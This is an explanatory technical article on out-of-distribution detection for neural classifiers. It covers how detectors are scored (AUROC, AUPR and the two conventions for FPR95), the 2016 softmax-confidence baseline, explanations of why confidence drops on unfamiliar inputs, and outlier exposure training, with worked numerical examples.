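# Out-of-distribution and anomaly detection: from the softmax confidence baseline to outlier exposure

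## What counts as an out-of-distribution input, and how are detectors scored?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine-learning model in use is unlike the data the model was trained on. The model is usually a classifier, a program (now mostly a neural network) that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as ten kinds of animal and vehicle or a handful of skin conditions. Its operators want a warning when an input belongs to none of these classes, so that a person can look at it or the system can act cautiously. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. It should reject the picture, but an ordinary classifier will label it as some kind of food.

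Statisticians had studied unusual data for decades, but the deep-learning version of the problem took its present shape in 2016, when *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* proposed a simple detector and a way to test it. Dan Hendrycks, who gave his affiliation as the University of California, Berkeley, wrote it with Kevin Gimpel of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, where Hendrycks did the work. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika of the University of Chicago and Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State trained a network on a separate collection of outliers. In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), Hendrycks, Mazeika (by then at Illinois) and two Berkeley colleagues had networks predict how far an image had been rotated. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution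 Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019), by Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues at Berkeley, Chicago, Illinois and the company Zendar, extended the work to hundreds of classes and to driving scenes. Hendrycks's Berkeley thesis, *Machine Learning Safety* (2022), collects much of this research. Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song, who co-wrote the *Scaling* paper, chaired the thesis committee, and Dietterich was a member.

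### Why a classifier always has an answer

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each class, its logit. A higher logit means more support for that class. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_k$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_k}}$$

A classifier with three classes, cat, dog and horse, might compute logits of 4, 2 and 1 for a photograph. The softmax converts these to probabilities of 84% for cat, 11% for dog and 4% for horse. If the photograph instead shows a teapot, the classifier still computes three logits and the three probabilities still sum to one, so no probability is left for "none of these". If the teapot's logits are 1, −1 and −2, the softmax again gives 84% for cat, because it depends only on the differences between logits.

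Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that because softmax exponentiates the logits, a small addition to one logit can change the probabilities a great deal, so an even spread over the classes is uncommon even for inputs unrelated to any of them. The top probability does tend to be somewhat lower on such inputs, and their detector uses this difference. None of this matters if every future input comes from the same source as the training data, which is the closed-world assumption on which most classifiers are built.

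### Which differences count

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Sources can differ in at least two ways, and researchers want a detector to respond differently to each.

A semantic shift introduces classes the model was never taught, while a covariate shift changes how inputs look but not their correct labels. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives examples from driving, where a bicycle is a semantic shift for a system that never learned bicycles, and nightfall is a covariate shift for a system trained only in daylight. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists denoising the input, discarding it and retraining the model as possible responses to different kinds of shift.

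Most work on OOD detection tries to detect only semantic shift. A good classifier should still label a blurred image of a dog as a dog. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions, such as medical images, where a model may have to reject any input that differs from its training data in any way.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark covering about 40 detection methods, found no precise definition of OOD in the earlier literature and supplied its own. Roughly, one distribution is OOD relative to another if nearly all of its probability lies in a region where the other has practically none. Pictures of cars, for example, are OOD for a dataset of labelled animals. Read literally, the definition would also include blurred photographs whenever the training set had no blurred ones, but *OpenOOD v1.5* counts a blurred dog as in-distribution (ID) because "dog" is one of the labels.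 In practice, the list of labels determines what counts as OOD, and the distinctions can be very fine. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, includes automobiles and trucks, yet a pickup truck from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a separate class for pickups, counts as OOD.

Researchers also distinguish near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training data, from far-OOD inputs, which plainly do not. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues put CIFAR-100 in the near group and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery in the far group. ImageNet's 1,000 classes were too varied for them to draw the line by meaning, so they drew it by how well existing detectors performed. That is a reasonable way to organise a benchmark, but "near" then means "hard for current detectors" and cannot also explain why those inputs are hard. The line has moved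 accordingly. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the benchmark, kept iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, apart from the far-OOD sets for ImageNet, but a year later it was one of them.

Anomaly detection is an older and broader term than OOD detection. Yang and colleagues' survey separates the two tasks by how they treat normal data. An anomaly detector treats all normal data as one group, often a single class, and may look for either kind of shift. For example, a scratch on a factory part is an anomaly even though the type of part hasn't changed. An OOD detector is added to a classifier with several classes and must not reduce its accuracy on them. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add that the training data for anomaly detection may contain some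 anomalies, whereas OOD detection assumes a clean set. Usage is looser than these definitions. Hendrycks, a co-author of the second survey, uses the two terms interchangeably in his thesis. Open-set recognition is nearly the same problem as OOD detection, but its benchmarks usually split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown instead of using a second dataset.

### The standard test

In 2016 there were few collections of anomalies for testing deep networks, so Hendrycks and Gimpel reused datasets built for ordinary classification. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They used its 10,000 test images, which the network had never processed, as the ID inputs, and photographs of scenes from another dataset, SUN, as the OOD inputs. They gave every image an anomaly score, higher for less familiar images, without using any information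 about which dataset it came from. They then checked whether the SUN images scored higher than the CIFAR-10 ones. In practical use, an operator would also set a threshold and flag every input that scores at or above it.

The test needs no extra labeling, since the dataset that an image came from serves as its label. Researchers disagree about whether telling datasets apart is the skill that a deployed system needs. The test also requires careful data preparation. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from one of their near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10 because they showed things that CIFAR-10 already covers, and 1,305 from a set of scenes. They also require separate OOD classes for training, tuning and the final test. Several earlier methods had tuned their settings on the same outliers used to score them, and the first OpenOOD had let training and test outliers share classes, which turns the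 task into ordinary supervised classification.

### Three measures and a worked example

Accuracy is a poor way to grade a detector, because if only one input in 10,000 is an anomaly, a detector that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time. Researchers report three other measures instead. Suppose a detector gives five ID inputs the anomaly scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and four OOD inputs the scores 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9.

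AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. There are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs here, and the detector ranks 18 of them correctly, so its AUROC is 90%. The two errors occur because the ID input at 0.7 outranks the OOD inputs at 0.5 and 0.6. Random guessing gives 50%. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale, which they called debatable: 90% and above is excellent, 80 to 90% is good, and 70 to 80% is fair.

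AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are positive, and recall is the share of positives that the detector flags. Here OOD is the positive class. As the threshold falls, the first two inputs flagged are both OOD, so precision is 100% at each. The third is the ID input at 0.7, so precision is 75% (three of four) at the third OOD input and 80% (four of five) at the fourth. Averaging these four precision values, a common way to estimate the area, gives 89%.

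FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the positive class. With only four OOD inputs, reaching 95% means catching all four, which requires lowering the threshold to 0.5. One of the five ID inputs scores above 0.5, so FPR95 is 20%.

Unlike AUROC and FPR95, AUPR depends on how rare the positives are. If each ID input appears ten times, making 50 ID inputs against the same four OOD inputs, AUROC stays at 90% and FPR95 at 20%, but AUPR falls from 89% to 63%. AUPR figures are therefore comparable only between tests with the same ratio of OOD to ID inputs. About two-thirds of the images in the CIFAR-10 and SUN experiment were OOD, while Hendrycks and colleagues used one OOD input for every five ID inputs in the outlier exposure paper.

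An operator also has to choose a threshold, which a high AUROC does not determine. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) tested ODIN, a refinement of the softmax score, on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with photographs of house numbers as the outliers. The AUROC was 89.9%, at the top of "good" on the scale above. When they set the threshold to flag 5% of normal images, the detector missed 51% of the house numbers. A lower threshold, chosen using a different set of outliers, reduced the misses to 17% but raised false alarms to almost 20% of normal images.

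### Two meanings of FPR95

The example took OOD inputs as the positive class. Nothing obliges anyone to do so, and much of the literature does the reverse. With ID as positive, the detector must accept 95% of the normal inputs, and the false positives are the OOD inputs that it accepts along with them. In the example it has to accept all five ID inputs, including the one at 0.7, and lets through two OOD inputs of four. The same nine scores then give these results:

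| Measure | OOD as positive | ID as positive |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 90% | 90% |
| AUPR | 89% | 94% |
| FPR95 | 20% | 50% |

Swapping which class counts as positive does not change AUROC. It does change FPR95, which measures false alarms when anomalies are the positive class and missed anomalies when in-distribution inputs are.

In the outlier exposure paper, Hendrycks and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged as OOD. A year earlier, in the ODIN paper, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) had defined it as the share of OOD images mistaken for normal ones. Much later work followed their definition, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey of recent methods, presents it as the common one for images. OpenOOD treated ID as positive in its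 2022 version and OOD as positive in its 2023 version. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out that the convention varies and that some papers never state which one they use. They list Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 paper among those that treat ID as positive, while Zhang and colleagues cite it as a precedent for treating OOD as positive. The paper supports both readings because Hendrycks and Gimpel reported AUPR each way. FPR95 values from different papers should therefore be compared only after checking how each paper defines the metric.

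The ID-positive version has the practical advantage that an operator can set its threshold using normal data alone. The other version needs a sample of the anomalies, and in a benchmark its threshold changes with each OOD dataset. A deployed system has to use a single threshold for all inputs.

### When anomalies are rare

Benchmarks contain a far higher proportion of anomalies than most deployed systems will meet, which makes detectors look better than they would in use. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an anomaly, and a detector catches 95% of anomalies but also flags 5% of normal inputs. The operator then gets about 500 false alarms for each anomaly.

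The general formula, with $\pi$ for the share of anomalies, TPR for the share of them that the detector catches and FPR for the share of normal inputs that it flags, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

At the one-to-five mix of the outlier exposure tests, such a detector would have a precision of 79%. With one anomaly in 10,000 inputs, the same detector would have a precision of 0.2%. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) points out that the two error rates carry over from one pool of inputs to another, but precision does not. In OOD detection, even the miss rate may not fully carry over, because the share of anomalies caught depends heavily on which anomalies arrive.

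In computer security, Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detection system. False alarms can outnumber correct alerts even when anomalies are not very rare. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) considers detectors for AI-generated images in a stream where 1% of the images are synthetic. Nearly nine in ten alerts from one detector would be false, while more than half the alerts from another, with about a ninth of the false positive rate, would be correct.

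How serious false alarms are depends on what each alarm triggers. Sending 5% of inputs to a slower, more careful program may be acceptable, but stopping a car for 5% of them is not. If one input in 10,000 is an anomaly, and people must check every alarm and find at least half of them genuine, a detector that catches 95% of anomalies can flag only about one normal input in 10,500. Benchmarks usually score detectors at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies, but this doesn't show whether a detector can keep false alarms that low.

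## Why does a classifier's softmax confidence reveal unfamiliar inputs?

The detector that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016 needs no extra training and no examples of outliers. It takes the probabilities that a classifier computes anyway and keeps only the largest one, the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

$$\text{MSP}(x) = \max_i p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the softmax probability of class $i$. The anomaly score is the negative of the MSP, so inputs score higher when the classifier is less confident.

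The cat photograph in the earlier example, with logits of 4, 2 and 1, has an MSP of 0.84. Suppose the classifier computes logits of 1, 0 and −1 for a photograph of a teapot. Its MSP is then 2.72 / (2.72 + 1 + 0.37), or about 0.67. The anomaly scores are −0.84 for the cat and −0.67 for the teapot, so flagging every score above −0.75 catches only the teapot. This works because the teapot's MSP is lower than the cat's, even though a 67% probability that a teapot is a cat is absurd. If the teapot had the logits from the earlier example, the two photographs would score the same and the detector could not separate them.

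Hendrycks and Gimpel's main finding was that softmax confidence is misleading as an absolute number but useful for ranking inputs. They trained a classifier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and gave it images of random Gaussian noise. Its average confidence on the noise was 91%, compared with the 10% it would have had if it had spread probability evenly over the ten digits. Its confidence on real digits was usually higher, so MSP separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%.

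### What was new in 2016

Engineers in pattern recognition had long known that rejecting inputs with a low top probability gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections, provided the probabilities are correct. That condition fails when an input belongs to none of the known classes, so some researchers concerned with such inputs looked for a different kind of model.

In the early 1990s, Smyth's *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* described a fault monitor for the antennas that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory uses to track spacecraft. A neural network classified sensor readings as normal operation or one of three known faults. Smyth argued that such a classifier has no built-in way to detect unfamiliar data, so Smyth added a second model that estimated how probable the readings themselves were. When the antenna produced brief disturbances of unknown origin during one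 test, the combined system labelled them unknown, while the network alone assigned them to one of the known faults. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, from the same period, treats novel inputs as an important source of error in neural networks and gives a procedure for measuring how novel an input is.

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) came closest to the softmax confidence baseline. It reports that thresholding the softmax probability improves open-set recognition somewhat but does not solve the problem of "fooling images", which are unrecognisable pictures that a network labels with high confidence.

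Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore contributed mostly a standard way of testing the confidence threshold, which they did not invent. They applied this test to images, text and speech with the same simple detector. They also advised later researchers to compare any new detector with MSP on their own classifiers instead of copying figures from the 2016 paper. Salehi and colleagues, Hendrycks among them, credit the paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors for plant-disease classifiers, still compares every other method with negative MSP.

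### Detecting errors and detecting outliers

The 2016 paper covers two tasks. In error detection, all inputs come from the usual test set, and the detector has to pick out those the classifier gets wrong. AUROC here is the chance that a correctly classified input has a higher MSP than a misclassified one. It was 97% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100, falling as the classifiers' error rates rose from 1.7% to 5% to 21%. On text, it ranged from 82% for judging whether film reviews were positive to 96% for labelling parts of speech in newspaper text.

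Alarms based on softmax confidence would be less reliable in practice than these figures suggest. The CIFAR-10 classifier got only 5% of its answers wrong, but its confidence in those answers averaged 80%. With errors as the positive class, AUPR was 43%, far above the 5% expected from guessing but low enough to mean many false alarms.

In the second task, the detector has to separate ordinary test inputs from inputs that come from another source. The table shows selected results and the classifier's mean confidence on the OOD inputs.

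| Training data | OOD inputs | AUROC | Mean confidence on OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN scenes | 91% | 56% |
| MNIST digits | Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 96% | 86% |
| MNIST digits | notMNIST (printed characters) | 85% | 92% |
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 95% | 62% |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 held-out newsgroups | 75% | 65% |
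| 40 Reuters news subjects | 12 held-out subjects | 95% | 47% |
| Newswire | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| Newswire | Weblogs | 61% | 93% |

Mean confidence on outliers is a poor guide to how well MSP detects them. The digit classifier's mean confidence was 91% on noise and the newsgroup classifier's was only 65% on unfamiliar topics, yet detection worked better on the noise. Detection depends on the gap between a classifier's confidence on outliers and on ordinary inputs, and the newsgroup classifier presumably had low confidence on many ordinary posts too.

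Softmax confidence worked worst on the outliers closest to the training data. A network trained to label parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal* was 93% confident on words from weblogs, and using its confidence to detect them gave an AUROC of 61%, not much better than guessing. Hendrycks and Gimpel marked the weblogs as atypically close to the training data, noting that they are closer in style to newswire than tweets are.

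Some of these tests would not count as OOD detection under later definitions. They involve covariate shifts, since a product review is still positive or negative and a noun in a weblog is still a noun. A good classifier may label such inputs correctly, and if it does, there is no reason for its confidence to fall.

The image results probably make detection look easier than it is, because the in-distribution (ID) inputs seem to have excluded misclassified images. Hendrycks and Gimpel write in one place that the ID inputs were all the test images, and in another that they were only the correctly classified ones. The proportions in their results fit the second description. ID images made up 49% of the mix with Gaussian noise for CIFAR-10 but 43% for CIFAR-100, whose classifier made more mistakes. Misclassified images tend to have a low MSP, so leaving them out makes ID and out-of-distribution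 inputs easier to separate.

For speech, Hendrycks and Gimpel used a recurrent network that converts recordings from TIMIT, a collection of spoken English, into a sequence of phones, the individual sounds of speech. They mixed in eight kinds of background noise, such as airport and restaurant noise, at 30% volume. A listener could still hear the speakers clearly, but the network's errors more than doubled. MSP detected the noisy recordings with an AUROC of 98 to 100% and Chinese speech with an AUROC of 85%. This type of network predicts a "blank" symbol with high confidence at most moments, so they left out the blank's logit before computing the softmax.

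### A second detector that reconstructs the input

The near-perfect scores on noisy speech depended on the network. Hendrycks and Gimpel repeated the test with a fully connected network that labels short stretches of sound one at a time. Noise barely affected its error rate, which was 29.7% on the clean test set and averaged 30.4% on distorted recordings. The AUROC of MSP fell from 99% to 75% for airport noise and from 98% to 68% for restaurant noise, because MSP mainly measures whether an input confuses the classifier, and an unfamiliar input does not always do so. MSP may still be enough for an operator who only wants to catch mistakes.

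To detect unfamiliar inputs that the classifier handles well, they built a second detector in three steps:

1. They attached a decoder to the classifier, a set of layers that tries to rebuild the input from the classifier's internal features, and trained both on normal data.
2. They froze these parts and added a few more layers, the "abnormality module", which make use of the squared differences between the input and its reconstruction.
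3. They trained the new layers on clean and deliberately distorted inputs to output a score for how normal an input is.

On speech, this detector raised the average AUROC from 80% to 97%. The AUROC rose from 68% to 95% for restaurant noise and from 79% to 90% for Chinese speech. The training distortions were simple synthetic noises, while the test used realistic ones, so the detector had learned something more general than its training noises. On MNIST, the average rose from 93% to 100% after training on digits that Hendrycks and Gimpel had blurred, rotated or covered with Gaussian noise.

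The module has an advantage in this comparison because it trains on examples of abnormal data, though crude ones, while MSP uses none. On MNIST, one of the distortions used in training also resembles one of the tests. The published comparisons cover only speech and digits, and Hendrycks and Gimpel say the module beat the baseline on some tasks but not all.

### Why confidence tends to fall

The 2016 paper established that unfamiliar inputs tend to get lower confidence, but gave no detailed account of why. Later explanations concentrate on the network's final features, the numbers from which it computes the logits. Each logit is a weighted sum of these features plus a constant, which is usually small. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, leave out the constant and write the logit for class $i$ as

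$$z_i = \lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert \cos\theta_i$$

where $h$ is the list of features, treated as a vector, $w_i$ holds the weights for the class, and $\theta_i$ is the angle between the two. Confidence then depends on how strong the features are (the length of $h$) and on how well their pattern matches a single class (the angle). Halving the features halves every logit. The cat's logits of 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and its MSP drops from 84% to 63%. If the features shrank to nothing, each class would get 33%.

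Unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weaker features. Pearce and colleagues think of a deep network as a filter that training has tuned to pass only what distinguishes its classes. Most outliers lack those distinguishing features or have them in unusual combinations. To test the idea, they trained a network on digits shrunk to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels, then gave it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence were noisy, but all were shaped somewhat like digits.

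Detection also depends on how the class weights are arranged. Pearce and colleagues fixed the class weights of a classifier for three digits in various arrangements before training. Accuracy stayed near 99.5% in every case, but only the networks with evenly spread weights, or with weights learned in the usual way, were good at detecting pictures of clothing.

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) trained a network on six of the CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. Images of the known classes activated about ten features above a chosen level, compared with about six for images of the other four classes. In a second experiment, they blurred the object in each photograph to find which features depended on it. For novel objects, the absence of such features accounted for most of the drop in the largest logit. These results concern the largest logit rather than MSP,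 but the two scores are closely related. Dietterich and Guyer conclude that these detectors respond to missing familiar features and not to new ones. If so, a novel object with enough features of a known class will score as familiar even if its other features are new.

A more general pattern may explain this. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets of images and text. As inputs moved further from the training data, the networks' outputs moved towards the best prediction a model could make without using the input. For a classifier, that prediction is the frequency of each class in the training data. Kang and colleagues traced the effect to signals that shrink as they pass through the layers, until the network's constant terms dominate the output.

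This helps MSP when the classes are balanced, as they are in CIFAR-10. By the same reasoning, if 90% of the training data belonged to one class, the network's predictions on unfamiliar inputs would drift towards 90% confidence. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, which are altered on purpose to mislead the network, and they do not claim to know exactly when the pattern holds.

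Pearce and colleagues tried to measure why MSP fails. They trained networks on each of five small image datasets and used the other four as outliers. MSP averaged an AUROC of 87.7%. They attributed 4.2 points of the shortfall to the way softmax turns features into confidence, including cases where outliers land in high-confidence regions, and another 7.4 points to outliers whose final features overlapped with those of training images. This overlap is harder to fix because no score based only on those features can tell such images apart. It nearly disappeared when they used a network pretrained on a large image collection, although they tested that network on other datasets that differ greatly from one another, such as satellite images and pets.

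### Why confidence can approach 100% far from the data

Larger features have the opposite effect. Doubling the cat's logits raises its MSP from 84% to 98%, and multiplying them by ten brings it to within a few billionths of 100%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number also brings confidence close to 100%. Their theorem covers networks that use ReLU, a very common function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

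A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by an ever larger number $\alpha$. Because the regions are finite in number and convex, the point $\alpha x$ eventually enters one of them and never leaves. There, the logit for class $i$ is $\alpha \langle v_i, x\rangle + a_i$, where $v_i$ and $a_i$ are fixed. If class $k$ has the largest $\langle v_i, x\rangle$, its lead over every other class grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and so

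$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{i \neq k} e^{-\alpha\langle v_k - v_i,\, x\rangle + a_i - a_k}} \longrightarrow 1$$

The only condition is that no two classes share the same $v_i$ in that region, which is almost always true of a trained network. Dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax does not help, since a larger $\alpha$ cancels it out. Hein and colleagues also showed that networks whose outputs fade with distance from the training examples approach an even spread over the classes instead. The high confidence therefore depends on the architecture as well as the softmax.

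It is less clear how much the theorem matters for images. Pixel values have a fixed range, so they cannot be scaled up without limit, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply. Pearce and colleagues go further, arguing that it gives the wrong intuition. Moving a point far from the centre is the obvious way to make an outlier in a two-dimensional diagram, but the equivalent for a picture of a digit is multiplying its brightness, which gives an odd example of an unfamiliar image. The outliers that matter in practice are usually pictures of other things, which tend to have weaker features.

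Networks can still be overconfident on inputs within the valid pixel range. Hein and colleagues magnified random noise until their networks were 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. When they forced the pixel values back into the valid range, the networks remained more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

They also altered each noise image to raise the network's confidence as far as possible, changing each pixel by up to 30% of its range. The CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on the altered images was 100%. The AUROC was 3.5%, far worse than guessing, because MSP was higher for the altered noise than for nearly all real photographs. With ordinary photographs from other datasets as outliers, the same network had an AUROC of about 85 to 87%. MSP therefore detects outliers that arise by chance reasonably well, but performs very poorly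 on inputs designed to evade it.

One remedy is to change the architecture. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class and proves that, in a ReLU network, this class dominates the original ones far from the training data. Hein and colleagues instead trained networks to spread their probabilities evenly on noise and on its worst-case variations. For CIFAR-10, the median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3, so the effect was weaker but still present. The training also raised the AUROC for detecting photographs of house numbers from 85% to 98%. For CIFAR-100, whose pictures look much more like those of CIFAR-10, the AUROC stayed at about 85%.

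## How does outlier exposure train a network to flag inputs it has never seen?

Ordinary training does not penalise a classifier for being confident on unfamiliar inputs, because the training data contains none. Outlier exposure (OE) adds that penalty. In the 2018 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues took classifiers that already worked and trained them further on a large collection of inputs that belonged to none of their classes, pushing them to spread their probabilities evenly over the classes for these inputs. The anomaly score is still the negative of the maximum softmax probability (MSP), but the retrained network now computes it.

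*Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) had already introduced this penalty as the "confidence loss", mainly for use with outliers that a second network generates during training. Hendrycks and colleagues instead used real data, which is easy to download in bulk, and tested whether the training also helps against kinds of anomaly that were not in that data.

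### The training objective

In its general form, OE adds one term to whatever loss a model already minimises:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\Big[\mathcal{L}(f(x),y) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}^{\text{OE}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}}(f(x'),f(x),y)\big]\Big]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $\mathcal{L}$ is its original loss on a normal input $x$ with label $y$, $x'$ is a training outlier, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the outlier loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}}$. The outlier loss depends on the task, and models that estimate how probable an input is need a different one from classifiers.

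A classifier's ordinary loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. If it gives 91% to the right answer, the loss is only 0.09. An outlier has no correct class, so OE uses the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution to the prediction, which averages the same quantity over all $k$ classes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln p_i$$

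Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives an outlier a probability of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the other nine. The loss is −(ln 0.91 + 9 ln 0.01)/10, or about 4.15. If it gives every class 0.1, the loss is ln 10, or about 2.30, the lowest possible value. Nearly all of the 4.15 comes from the nine small probabilities, so the loss penalises ruling classes out more than favouring one.

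The slope of this loss with respect to the logit of class $i$ is $p_i - 1/k$. In the example, that is 0.81 for the top class and −0.09 for each of the others, so a training step lowers the top logit and raises the rest. The slopes reach zero when the probabilities are equal. Lee and colleagues wrote the penalty as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. It is smaller than the cross-entropy by the constant $\ln k$, so it has the same slopes.

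Hendrycks and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. At 0.5, the confident prediction above adds about 2.08 to the total loss, while a uniform one adds 1.15.

### Keeping the test anomalies out of training

Hendrycks and colleagues kept the training outliers separate from the anomalies used in the test. They took the outliers for the small-image classifiers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a set of pictures scraped from the web, after removing the CIFAR images from it. The outliers for the text classifiers were sentences from Wikipedia.

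Most of the image classifiers trained for 10 more epochs (passes over the normal training data) with the outlier term included. The classifier for Places365, a large set of scene photographs, trained for five more epochs, and the text classifiers for two. In training, the batches of outliers were twice as large as the batches of normal images. Only the tests used the ratio of one OOD input to five ID inputs.

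Hendrycks and colleagues chose the method's settings using separate validation anomalies, made, for example, by shuffling the patches of a normal image, averaging two images or altering the colours.

Two leading methods of the time were less strict. ODIN, described in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, divides the logits by a constant and nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence, which tends to rise more for normal images. Liang, Li and Srikant chose the constant and the size of the nudge separately for each OOD dataset, using 1,000 images from that dataset. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) notes that this gives one nudge size per OOD dataset in the benchmark. Lee and colleagues likewise used 1,000 images from each OOD dataset to tune the weight of their penalty, the batch size and the learning rate, and reported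 the best test result for each method.

Liang and colleagues did find that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant, so the tuning may not have inflated ODIN's scores by much. But a deployed detector has to use one set of settings against anomalies that nobody has collected. In *outlier exposure*, the page that accompanies their code, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich say the practical difference from ODIN is that OE needs neither a separate model nor separate tuning for each OOD dataset.

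### Results on images and text

The table gives MSP's results before and after the extra training. FPR95 here is the share of normal images wrongly flagged. Each figure is an average over several kinds of test anomaly, including synthetic noise, textures and photographs from other datasets.

| Training data | FPR95 before | FPR95 after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
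| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

These are large gains for a few epochs of extra training. With the CIFAR-10 classifier and the test's mix of one anomaly to five normal images, about two in three flagged images would be anomalies, up from one in three.

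Although OE improved detection on average, it gave almost no gain in the hardest cases, where the anomalies closely resembled the training data. These included flagging CIFAR-10 images with a CIFAR-100 classifier, and flagging scenes of 69 other types with a classifier for the 365 scene types in Places365.

For text, Hendrycks and colleagues reported the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 90% of anomalies, so these figures are not comparable with the image results. Outlier exposure lowered the rate from 42.4% to 4.9% for a classifier of newsgroup posts, from 43.5% to 0.8% for a classifier of question types, and from 74.9% to 27.3% for a classifier of sentiment in film reviews.

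Fine-tuning with OE barely reduced classification accuracy, raising the CIFAR-10 classifier's error rate from 5.16% to 5.27%. When Hendrycks and colleagues instead trained a network from scratch with outliers present throughout, its error rate was 4.26% and its FPR95 fell further, to about 6%. Fine-tuning takes less compute than training from scratch, but it does not necessarily give the best results.

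The method also works with detectors other than MSP. DeVries and Taylor proposed giving a classifier a "confidence branch", an extra output between 0 and 1 that estimates how far to trust the classifier's answer. Hendrycks and colleagues added $0.5 \log b(x')$ to the loss, where $b$ is the branch's output, so that training pushes the output towards zero on outliers. For CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 49.3% with that network's MSP, 38.7% with the branch and 20.8% with the branch after OE. On Tiny ImageNet, the branch alone did slightly worse than MSP, at 66.9% against 64.3%, but OE lowered the branch's FPR95 to 20.1%. These results come from a different network than those in the table, so the two sets show how much OE helps each detector but can't show which detector is better.

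### Calibration when some inputs are outliers

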